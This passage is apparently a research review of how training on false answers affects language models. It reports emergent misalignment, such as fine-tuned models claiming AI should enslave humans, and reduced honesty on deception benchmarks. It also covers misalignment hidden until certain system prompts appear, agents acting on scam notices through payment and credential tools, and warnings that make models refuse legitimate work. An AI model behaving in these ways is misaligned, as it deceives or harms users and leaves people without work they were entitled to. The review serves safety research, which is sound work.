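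The last figure is below the 25% that guessing gives on MMLU. A model that had merely lost its knowledge should score about 25%, so this one must still have some information about which answer is right and tend to avoid it. Asked which planet humans live on, the model trained only on false answers chose the Sun. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations of a text, its score hardly differed from that of the model trained on correct answers.

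The sharp drop between 75% and 100% suggests that a minority of correct answers is enough to keep a model from learning to answer wrongly as a rule. Training the fully corrupted model on correct answers restored most, but not all, of its performance. The published version's abstract describes full recovery as "verging on irreversible", which seems too strong given how much performance returned.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples from one field (coding, finance, health or law), of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. The errors were either obvious or subtle, except in coding, where they were all obvious. Another language model then graded its answers to 100 new questions in the same field and to unrelated questions that test for harmful attitudes.

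In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply as the share of correct data increased from 10% to 25%, then leveled off. Harmful attitudes became noticeable only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and wrong code did not have this effect at any share. Ouyang and colleagues recommend that at least 50% of the data be correct for reliable behavior.

The paper contradicts itself about the effect of small amounts of wrong data. The results section describes the effect of 10–25% wrong data as insignificant, but the discussion claims that it increased harmful outputs tenfold. The graphs fit the results section better. The paper also includes no model fine-tuned only on correct data. The "100% correct" point in the graphs is the original GPT-4o, so some of the difference between it and the model fine-tuned on 90% correct data may come from fine-tuning itself.

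### From wrong answers to harmful behavior

The tests for harmful attitudes come from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. In the original experiment, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. On eight selected questions unrelated to the training tasks, the model then gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples, such as that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o gave none before this fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's rate was 6% on a preregistered set of 48 questions, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

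The effect extends to factual claims. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with emergent misalignment scored 47.4% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, below the original model. Training on flawed code thus made the models more likely to choose common misconceptions, though the training data contained none.

Bad advice, unlike flawed code, usually contains false statements. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, compared with less than 5% before. The rate was generally highest on questions about safety and harm, which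 are closest to the training data.

Bad advice is both false and harmful, so these results don't show which property matters. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) therefore used harmless wrong answers about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write wrong answers and make them progressively worse, then sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a level-one answer was Madrid and a level-five answer was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

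Qwen3.6-27B was fine-tuned separately on each level. For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The other three subjects showed the same trend, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers in free-form writing but still assigned the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

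Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that misalignment comes from asserting what the model still represents as false. The five levels can't establish this alone, because worse answers are also more absurd. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers generated two sets of answers for each of 12 facts, both asserting the same false outcome. For one set, they told a model to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described to the model a coherent world in which the outcome was true. They removed these instructions before training, so only the questions and answers remained.

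For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent story produced less misalignment. Across facts, misalignment also rose with how strongly a truth probe still favored the true version after training (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions, leaving out one exception). This is not proof, because there were so few facts and the probe has the usual uncertainties. But it suggests that the documents used in SDF, which also tell a coherent story, would make a model less harmful than bare false answers do. Nobody has tested this directly, since the study used only question-and-answer training.

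### Dishonesty and hidden effects

Training on wrong answers can also make a model less honest about facts it can state correctly. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own plain answer when a situation gives it a reason to lie. For example, a model may say that a product contains harmful substances when asked plainly, but tell a customer that the product is safe. The paper compared Llama 3.1 8B trained on wrong answers with the same model trained on correct ones. On one part of MASK, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics answers and 56.9 after training on correct ones. For medical answers, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1.

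The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. On another part of the benchmark, wrong mathematics had the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training data. When the bad advice made up 1% of the data, one model's honesty fell by 25% from its original level, but another's fell by only 8%. On a separate test of deception, the second model was less deceptive with 5% bad data than with none, and less deceptive with 50% than with 30%. The evidence that mostly false data has an effect is reasonably good, but the effect of a 1% share looks unreliable.

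Ordinary tests can also miss the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of flawed code and good chat data, and it gave almost no misaligned answers even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code. But when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, 25% of the answers were misaligned, and 22% were misaligned when only 20% of the mixture was flawed code. This may explain why Ouyang and colleagues saw no effect from wrong code, since their mixtures always contained at least 10% correct examples.

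The effects of training on false trivia can stay hidden in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 confidently wrong trivia answers, under a system prompt that told it to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 12% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers and about 22% when another model had. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model and found that, under certain system prompts, it gave false answers to direct questions of any kind, not just trivia.

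### Learning new facts that are true

Some of the damage may not depend on the claims being false. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether learning true but unfamiliar facts makes a model fabricate answers to other questions. They sampled many answers from PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

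The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped early, before it had learned many of them, they did almost no harm. As it learned more, its accuracy on other questions fell. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ the numbers of each kind that the model had learned so far. The accuracy in percent was close to

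$$36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

The formula gives 44.2% for a model that has learned a set of only known facts, and 28.6% for one that has learned a set of unknown facts. Accuracy fell even on facts that the model had known very well. After training only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of questions about those facts it had known very well correctly if training stopped early, but 55.8% once it had learned the whole training set.

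*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes later work that points to two causes of such hallucinations. When a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it tends to imitate the answers that accompanied unfamiliar questions in its training. Newly learned answers also become more probable in contexts where they are irrelevant. Both can happen with true facts, so without a control trained on true facts, researchers studying false training may attribute the effects of novelty to falsehood.

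The blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes training two Llama 3 models on synthetic documents about three false claims, then using a truth probe to score simple statements such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between the scores of true and false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The gap did not shrink after training on travel bookings or ordinary conversations, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, about as much as the false claims did. This weakens the post's conclusion that false facts specifically reduce the gap. Documents in the same style about true facts would have been a better control.

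The post also tested related statements, such as whether schools had updated their science curricula in response to a supposed new dwarf planet. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the scores of related statements rose for all three claims, but the scores of unrelated statements shifted too. In the larger model, the scores of related statements rose for only one claim, so training on a false claim doesn't always raise the scores of statements that would follow from it.

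### Persona, damage or leakage

These wider effects have three possible explanations. Training may have damaged the model in general, the false content may have spread to related facts, or the model may have learned to speak as an untruthful character, or persona.

General damage explains the losses that truthful training also causes, including most of the drop in MMLU scores in the capitals study and much of what Gekhman and colleagues found. But it should push a model toward random errors, so it can't explain why Cho's model scored below chance, or why models with emergent misalignment can keep their abilities and give coherent, hostile answers.

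Leakage fits the capitals and bushfire results best because the errors stayed close to the false content, as in the currency answers and the mentions of arrests without the number. Training on one text also changes the model's answers to other questions that depend on the same weights, so some spread of this kind is expected. But leakage does not easily explain how training on a wrong answer about the Eiffel Tower could lead to advice that harms a user.

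The persona explanation covers that case. As with wrong answers in a prompt, the model may in effect infer what kind of author is answering, and such an author would probably behave badly elsewhere too. The best evidence is that the effect depends on apparent intent. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when the users in the training data asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, although the code was the same. (Dubiński and colleagues later found some in GPT-4.1, but only with prompts that resembled the training data.) The persona explanation would also explain why misalignment grows as the answers become more wrong, since an honest person could make an arithmetic mistake but would not sincerely claim that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

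Experiments on the models' activations support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions that were common to four unrelated kinds of bad data and present before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without any bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The persona doesn't seem to depend on how a model's pretraining text portrays AI. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models whose pretraining text differed in this way all became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

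Measures of persona are not yet good enough to predict how much harm a dataset will cause. Using one such measure, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on false answers shifted their models toward dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulation. But when they used it to screen the training data, the two versions of each false fact got similar scores, even though training on one version caused more misalignment.

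If the persona account is right, training on a false claim that its writers sincerely believed should mostly cause leakage, while training on answers that the model recognizes as lies should do broader harm. Most misinformation that reaches training data by accident is probably closer to the sincere kind. The experiments provide little evidence about this kind because language models wrote nearly all the wrong answers. Betley and colleagues mention one exception, a study of incorrect answers written by people. Training on these also caused broad misalignment, but the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherent output, which looks more like general damage than a new persona.

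## Whether repeated falsehoods build on themselves

Training on false claims can affect answers on subjects that the training text never mentioned. Falsehoods might also multiply when models' outputs become inputs. A chatbot's reply becomes part of the prompt for its next reply, one model's article can become another model's source, and AI agents that work together read each other's messages. According to the amplification hypothesis, a false output that becomes an input makes the next output more likely to be false. This is a stronger claim than that errors add up over a long conversation, which would happen even if no answer affected the next.

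### A two-state model

Suppose a model starts out truthful, slips into falsehood with probability $p$ at each step, and never returns. If $p$ is 1%, the chance that it is still truthful after 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to estimate how long a task a model can complete, assuming that its accuracy per step is constant and that any error ruins the task. At 99% accuracy, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps.

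A model whose slips had no effect on later answers would have the same 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one, so the figure isn't evidence of amplification. Amplification would change the number of false answers after a slip. Over 100 steps, independent slips would make one answer false on average, but the average would be 37 if every answer after the first slip were also false.

Now suppose that a model in the false state returns to the truth with probability $r$ at each step. The probability $f_t$ that it is in the false state after $t$ steps follows

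$$f_{t+1} = (1-r)\,f_t + p\,(1-f_t)$$

and approaches a long-run level of

$$f^* = \frac{p}{p+r}$$

The table shows the results for $p$ = 1%.

| Chance of returning per step ($r$) | Chance of being in the false state after 100 steps | Long-run false share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, a false answer has no effect on the next one, which is false 1% of the time either way. When $r$ is 10%, a false answer raises the chance that the next one is false from 1% to 90%. This is very strong amplification, but 91% of the answers are still true in the long run. Most answers are false in the long run only if the model is less likely to return to the truth after a false answer than to give a false answer after a true one.

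Real language models don't have a fixed $p$ and $r$. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, for example, one wrong answer hardly affected the next, while ten made it answer wrongly about 70% of the time under most prompts. The simplified model is still useful because it shows that anyone arguing for lock-in has to explain why a language model would almost never return to correct answers.

### The Waluigi argument

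*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) is the best-known attempt at such an explanation. Its name comes from Nintendo's Luigi and his rival Waluigi. It starts from the idea that a model in effect infers what kind of character is speaking. A chatbot instructed to behave well could be a sincere character (a "luigi") or a deceiver who is pretending (a "waluigi"), and the model's replies mix its predictions of what each would say.

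A deceiver can imitate good behavior, so a good reply never rules him out. But a sincere character would never openly turn against his instructions, so one such reply permanently removes the sincere character from the mixture. Nardo concludes that a long enough conversation will always end with the deceiver. The post's evidence is a collection of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never became polite again. This evidence is weak because people are more likely to share conversations that went badly and stayed bad.

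Commenters on the post found a gap in the reasoning. Suppose luigi always says "A", waluigi says "A" or "B" with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each "A" halves the odds that the speaker is waluigi, so after ten of them the probability of waluigi is 1 in 1,025. Measured from the start, the chance that "B" ever appears is only 50%. In the two-state model, $p$ shrinks with every good answer, so a collapse is not inevitable.

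The argument works better if the model can see only part of the conversation. If it sees only the last ten answers, the probability of waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a "B" will eventually appear, after about 2,050 answers on average once the window is full. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo's follow-up post, presents a toy model of this kind, in which an exposed deceiver stays openly hostile and the conversation eventually contains nothing else. But the wait grows very quickly with the length of the window. With 20 visible answers in the commenters' example, the chance of a "B" is about 1 in 2 million per answer. The follow-up adds that waluigis are not the only states in which a model can get stuck, or the likeliest. A model can also repeat a phrase such as "the dog and the dog and" indefinitely.

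The assumption that one bad answer is decisive is harder to defend for factual claims, because honest people do get facts wrong, whereas an honest assistant may never declare a rebellion. In the earlier Bayesian example, a reliable author is wrong 2% of the time and an unreliable one 90%. A wrong answer multiplies the odds that the author is unreliable by 45, and a right answer divides them by about 10, so two right answers more than cancel one wrong one.

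Nardo's deceiver is harder to rule out because he usually tells the truth. If he errs only 10% of the time, it takes about 19 right answers to offset the evidence from one wrong answer. But even a model that was certain it was imitating him would still answer correctly 90% of the time. Lock-in therefore also requires that he stop pretending once he has been caught. A fictional villain might do this, but there is little reason to expect it of a source that got a date wrong.

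### Errors that snowball within one answer

An early error can also lead to another in the same answer. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US state ever had a senator who attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before working through the problem, and then justified the answer. GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, which equals 9685.

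In new conversations, Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about its false justifications. GPT-4 recognized 87% of its own as false, and ChatGPT 67%. The models had evidently made many claims they could recognize as wrong. They probably did so because text that follows a "No" usually supports that answer. The recognition rates may be somewhat too high, because all the claims tested were false and a model that tends to answer "no" would score well.

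The same design makes the models look worse on the original questions. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that leaned toward "no" would get nearly every question wrong. GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly, compared with 39.9% for ChatGPT, generally the weaker model.

Asking the models to think step by step reduced errors to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. This supports the explanation that the models had committed to an answer before they could work it out. Some snowballing remained, however. When GPT-4 still got the final answer wrong, about 95% of its responses contained a false claim that it could recognize separately. Raising the temperature did not help.

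These results describe models from early 2023, and most leading models now reason before they answer. The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues is a better guide to newer models. They call the effect of past errors on later answers "self-conditioning", and found that it disappeared in models that reasoned first. A version of GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

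A more recent paper, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), also describes reasoning as removing self-conditioning. In its tests, models could maintain a simple counter in conditions where the running total went wrong, probably because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it. The paper also cites Laban and colleagues (2025), who found that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. That finding and the one about reasoning can both be right, because redoing a sum does not require a model to notice that it misunderstood the task several turns ago.

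### Agents that read each other's answers

An error has more ways to spread in a group of agents, but other agents can also correct it. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups in which no agent tries to deceive the others. Three copies of the same model discussed a question for up to five turns, after one, two or all three had read a passage that supported a wrong answer. The group's answer was either the result of a vote or, under a rule the paper calls consensus, the last speaker's answer. The tests used three open models and questions about common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgment.

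A group with one misinformed member can look resistant because the other two outvote it. Becker and colleagues therefore compared each debate with the majority answer of three copies that had read the same passages but never communicated. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting without discussion. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debating agents voted, so the falsehood spread through discussion.

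With two or three misinformed agents, discussion usually raised accuracy over the silent vote, by up to 24 points when the agents voted and by up to 29 under the consensus rule. The main exception was Llama 3.3 on common-sense questions, where discussion led to lower accuracy than the silent vote. Even with discussion, groups in which all three agents had read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it.

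When an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it adopted the other's answer no more often than when it disagreed with another uninformed agent. But misinformed agents disagreed with their peers in 50% to 93% of pairs, compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents, so their peers had more chances to switch. Other agents adopted the false answer more often when the misinformed agent spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

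True information often had more influence than false information. On the common-sense questions, giving one of the three agents a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the corresponding loss. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and one model did not show it.

Over successive turns, the groups converged on an answer instead of drifting toward the false one. Five turns are too few to rule out a slow drift, and the groups contained copies of a single model, which probably share many of the same weaknesses. The test was also hard, because the debates used only passages that two other models had judged to support the wrong answer. These passages misled single agents much more than the others did.

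### Articles that return as sources

Liu tested a longer loop, in which models write articles and later use them as sources. The test used twelve facts, each with a correct and a false version. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in 2015 in Washington, and the false version placed it in Houston. Four models (Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash) each wrote two short articles per round for five rounds. Every article drew on twelve texts. Six gave the false version, two gave the correct one, and two provided neutral context. From the third round on, the remaining two were either the model's own articles from the previous round or outside texts of the same length.

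This table gives the results for the final round, as classified by GLM. Each condition had 96 articles, and the changes are in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Article | Outside texts | Returned articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 (2.08 to 13.54) |
| Contains it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 (−4.17 to 11.46) |
| Endorses it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 (−22.92 to 6.25) |

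False claims could become more common while endorsement fell because the models turned assertions into reports of what others say. For example, one article stated that most community posts placed the briefing in Houston, while others placed it in Washington. This repeats the false claim without endorsing either location. The difference between the two conditions is probably because each outside text gave only one version, while a returned article often gave both. A model that receives articles with both versions has more reason to mention both and less reason to adopt either.

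Only the rise in complete false claims has an interval that excludes zero, and it came mostly from Kimi, which produced six of the seven additional articles with the false claim. Qwen produced the other one, and the remaining two models showed no change. When Qwen classified the articles instead, the total rose by five, with Kimi up seven and DeepSeek down two. Most articles contained the false claim in both conditions, as expected when six of the twelve sources assert it.

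The results don't show an effect that builds up over rounds. If errors compounded, the gap between the two conditions should widen. Over the last three rounds together, 77.1% of articles with returned sources contained the false claim without rejecting it, compared with 72.6% of those with outside texts, a gap of 4.5 points. In the final round alone, the gap was 4.2 points. Returning the articles seems to have raised the level of false claims early on and then kept it about the same.

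Liu also tested whether removing the false detail from returned articles would break the loop. In articles that reported the claim without endorsing or rejecting it, Liu replaced the detail with a generic phrase, changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location", but kept the correct version and the mention of a dispute. GLM and DeepSeek then wrote new articles from either the edited texts or the originals.

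This made almost no difference. In one run, with the original texts, 35 of 48 articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it, compared with 36 with the edited texts. In a second run, 36 did so with either version. After reading an edited text, GLM still wrote that most posts placed the briefing in Houston, because the other sources still contained the name. Outside the main set, editing did stop GLM from repeating one false quotation in both runs. The experiment left about half of the returned articles unedited because they did not qualify or the edits failed a check, which would also weaken any effect. Still, the false claims seem to persist mainly because false texts keep entering from outside the loop.

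### Feedback through what a model sees next

An error can also make later errors more likely by changing which claims a model encounters, as when a news feed shows readers more of what they have accepted. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) simulated this with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tuned the model to judge whether claims are true, but weakened the training signal for false claims worded in one style, such as an appeal to authority. They trained separate models for five styles, plus a baseline with no weakening.

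Training on four of the five styles raised the average probability that the model accepted a false claim from 53.2% to between 54.8% and 58.5%. Models trained on the emotional style accepted fewer false claims, and the simulation excluded them. In the detailed results, the increases hardly depended on the framing, although the paper describes them as specific to it, with some spillover. The model trained on appeals to authority accepted false claims about five percentage points more often in every style, including the original wording, and the increases for the other three models were just as even. The training seems to have made these four models slightly more credulous in general.

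Each model then judged 100 claims in a row. When it accepted a claim, the next one came from the five most similar claims it had not yet seen, and if the accepted claim was false, the next one was false too. When it rejected a claim, the next one was chosen at random. For comparison, De Lima and colleagues ran a version in which every claim was chosen at random. The table shows the total log probability the models gave to the correct judgments, where 0 would be perfect.

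| Style with weakened training | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | −128.8 | −110.6 |
| Authority | −147.9 | −115.1 |
| Consensus | −136.7 | −115.0 |
| Prestige | −137.6 | −111.6 |
| Sensationalist | −144.6 | −114.5 |

The results mostly support the paper's conclusion that small differences compound under feedback and largely disappear without it. The authority model scored 19.1 below the baseline with feedback but only 4.5 below without it. The prestige and sensationalist models' gaps also shrank by at least three quarters without feedback, but the consensus model's gap only fell from 7.9 to 4.5.

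The compounding came from the selection rule, which kept showing false claims to a model that had just accepted one. The models weren't imitating their own mistakes, because they judged each claim separately and never saw their earlier answers. If we assume that half of all claims are false and ignore the effect of similarity, a model that accepts 53.2% of false claims would accept roughly 36 false claims in every 100 claims it sees under this rule, compared with about 27 if the claims were random. A model that accepts 58.5% would accept about 41, compared with about 29. The rule roughly doubles the difference between the models, but it doesn't make the difference grow without limit.

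The strength of this feedback depends heavily on the simulation's rule that false claims follow false claims, which real news feeds would rarely apply so strictly. The evidence also comes from one small model. Mistral 7B was excluded from the simulation because weakening the training signal made it accept fewer false claims.

### Growth, decay or a stable level

Whether falsehoods grow depends on how much of the input comes from the loop itself and how strongly each false input affects the output. Let $w$ be the share of the input that comes from outside and $x$ the share of that outside text that is false. Suppose that the false share of the output is $a$ times the false share of the whole input. The false share $s$ then changes from round to round according to

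$$s_{\text{next}} = a\,[\,w x + (1-w)\,s\,]$$

If $a(1-w)$ is less than 1, it settles at

$$s^* = \frac{a\,w\,x}{1 - a(1-w)}$$

For example, suppose half of the input comes from outside and 10% of that half is false. If the model passes on errors in proportion ($a = 1$), the output also settles at 10% false. If it corrects some of them ($a = 0.8$), the output settles at about 7%, and if it adds to them ($a = 1.5$), at 30%. The false share keeps growing until nearly everything is false only when $a$ reaches 2. This example is simplified, since $a$ will usually change as false text becomes more common, but it shows why amplification often produces a higher stable level instead of runaway growth.

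The share of false claims is therefore most likely to grow when a model works mainly from its own output and can't check it, as when a model without reasoning has to defend an answer it has already given. A selection rule that keeps selecting similar false claims has a comparable effect. The share should fall when the model can redo the work from reliable information, or when the conversation ends and the false text drops out of the prompt. It is likely to stay stable when outside sources keep supplying both true and false versions. In Liu's experiment, ten of the twelve texts always came from outside, so by this formula $a$ would have to reach 6 for the false share to keep growing.

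These experiments all kept the models' weights fixed while the loop ran. A loop through training, in which one model's false articles enter the next model's training text, could behave differently. Claims learned from synthetic documents hold up much better under challenge than claims in a prompt, so models might return to the truth much less often. But the false articles would first have to pass the data filters and then compete with true text on the same subject. The experiments on prompts, agents and news feeds can't show which effect would be stronger.

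## Warnings and training that make models repeat less

Prompts and fine-tuning can also make a model repeat fewer false claims. The most direct remedy is to remove the false text, which *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested on prompts that contained both a false statement and in-context examples supporting it. In Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised the share of answers that fit reality by 29.8 percentage points on average. Removing only the statement raised it by 7.5 points, and removing both raised it by 43.8. Halawi and colleagues found that switching off the attention heads that copy false labels also recovers some accuracy. But the people who run a model rarely know in advance which text is false, so they can instead warn the model about false information or train it to reject false claims. Both methods can make it reject true claims too.

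### Scoring true and false items together

Suppose that three versions of a model each judge 100 false claims and 100 true ones. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Version | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Correct judgments out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 90 | 130 (65%) |
| Distrusts nearly everything | 90 | 15 | 105 (52.5%) |
| Selective | 80 | 85 | 165 (82.5%) |

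A test with only false claims would rank the second version first, although it makes more mistakes than the original. The susceptibility rate has the same weakness, because it covers only cases where the supplied information is wrong.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) got a result close to the second row in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, when they trained Llama-3.1-70B only to resist wrong answers from a conversation partner. After training, the model adopted the misinformation on 15.1% of questions in Farm, the persuasion dataset that Han and colleagues also used, down from 60.8%. But when the model was wrong and its partner offered the right answer, it ended up with the right answer only 13.7% of the time, down from 61.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary trivia questions, before anyone challenged it, fell from 73.1% to 43.9%, partly because some training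 runs produced a model that refused to answer. The Farm score alone would not have revealed this failure, because a model that never answers can't adopt misinformation.

### Acting on notices that a model distrusts

Kanaan and colleagues tested defenses on their 196 pairs of false and legitimate notices, which OpenAI models wrote. Seventy-nine of the false notices asked for credentials or payments, much like familiar scams, and the other 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed schedule or location. In the main test, the five models rated each notice from 1 to 7 before a user asked them to act on it. Simulated tools let them submit forms, send payments, message contacts and add calendar events. An action counted as harmful if the tool call was complete and contained the harmful details, such as a one-time code. The table gives the percentage of notices each model acted on.

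| Model | False, no rating step | False, rating first | False and rated 3 or lower | False, after a warning | Legitimate, rating first | Legitimate, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 75 | 63 | 53 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91 | 83 | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97 | 72 | 67 | 52 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48 | 29 | 27 | 7 | 89 | 48 |

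The third column of figures shows the gap between stated distrust and action. Four of the five models were more likely to act on notices they rated higher, but they often acted on ones they rated low too. Gemini refused every credential and payment scam but acted on 48% of the false logistics notices, which it rated only 1.7 on average. The gap was just as wide on 204 real scam text messages and fact-checked false claims, where the four open models acted on 65% to 99% of those they distrusted.

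The user's direct request explains much of this. In one variation, the user passed on the notice and the necessary details and left the decision to the assistant. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and among distrusted notices they fell from 67% to 27%. But legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. In another variation, adding spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam lowered the average rating by 0.96 points but the rate of harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. The models seem to have responded more to being told to act than to how suspicious the notice looked.

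Some of these actions are less alarming than they look from the figures. A false notice about a changed room can look exactly like a true one, so a model may have no good reason to treat them differently. Kanaan and colleagues also didn't separate tool calls made with a warning to the user from those made without one, though sending a payment is worse if the model doesn't first tell the user that the message looks like fraud.

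Asking the models to rate a message before acting on it partly protected them. Without that step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average (27 for credentials and payments, 7 for logistics). People rarely ask an assistant for such a rating, so the figures with a rating step probably understate the risk in ordinary use. Reminding the model of its own rating just before the request lowered harmful actions by another 16 points on average, about as much as a warning did.

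### Warnings and prebunking

The 44-word warning described urgent deadlines, account checks and fee requests as common in fraud, and told the model to verify such claims through an official channel before acting. Compared with an unrelated message, it lowered the rate of harmful actions by 8 to 21 points in four models. The effect on Qwen3-14B, which acted on almost everything, was too small to distinguish from chance.

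Kanaan and colleagues also tried prebunking, a method from psychology that shows people a weakened form of a misleading claim, with a refutation, before they encounter the full claim. Their two prebunks added examples of generated misinformation to a warning. One used examples written like news reports, and the other used notices that, like those in the test, told the reader to do something. Neither beat the short warning on any model, and both did significantly worse on Llama. All three messages made the models better at rating legitimate notices above false ones. Even Qwen3-14B improved at this while its actions barely changed, so better ratings didn't reliably lead to safer behavior.

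Examples helped more in an earlier test by the same researchers, which used 20 handwritten notices. Gemma-2-27B acted harmfully in 77% of trials with no warning, 44% with a warning, and 23% with a warning and one worked example. It still carried out about 90% of legitimate requests. But adding the example gave no advantage on the smaller Gemma, and the warning worked better alone on Llama. The example also resembled one of the test notices, though the models never acted harmfully on that notice even without a warning.

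The main drawback of warnings is that models also do less legitimate work. With a warning, Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but its legitimate ones fell from 89% to 48%. If half of all notices were false, its share of correct decisions would have dropped from 80% to 70.5%. The wording probably contributed, because the warning included an instruction to verify claims first. None of the model's tools could look anything up, so the safest way to obey was to do nothing.

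In practice, far fewer than half of all messages are false, which makes the cost more important. Let $\pi$ be the share of false notices, $\Delta_H$ the drop in harmful actions and $\Delta_L$ the drop in legitimate ones. If one harmful action costs $c_H$ and one missed legitimate action costs $c_L$, the warning is worthwhile when

$$\frac{c_H}{c_L} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta_L}{\Delta_H}$$

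For Gemini, $\Delta_L/\Delta_H$ is 0.41/0.22, or about 1.9. If false and legitimate notices are equally common, a harmful action has to be about twice as bad as a missed task for the warning to be worthwhile. If only one notice in a hundred is false, it has to be about 185 times as bad, or about 35 times for Gemma-2-27B, which lost less legitimate work. A stolen bank login may well be that bad, but a wrong calendar entry is not, which favors warnings that apply only to risky actions over a general instruction to be suspicious.

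Warnings can do much less harm when a model only has to answer a question. Becker and colleagues added a sentence to their group debates saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, this warning significantly raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the agents voted. When the passage was true, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was significant. Adding a fourth agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never helped. The warning probably did little harm because the agents could use their own knowledge, which they couldn't do for a notice from a fictional university.

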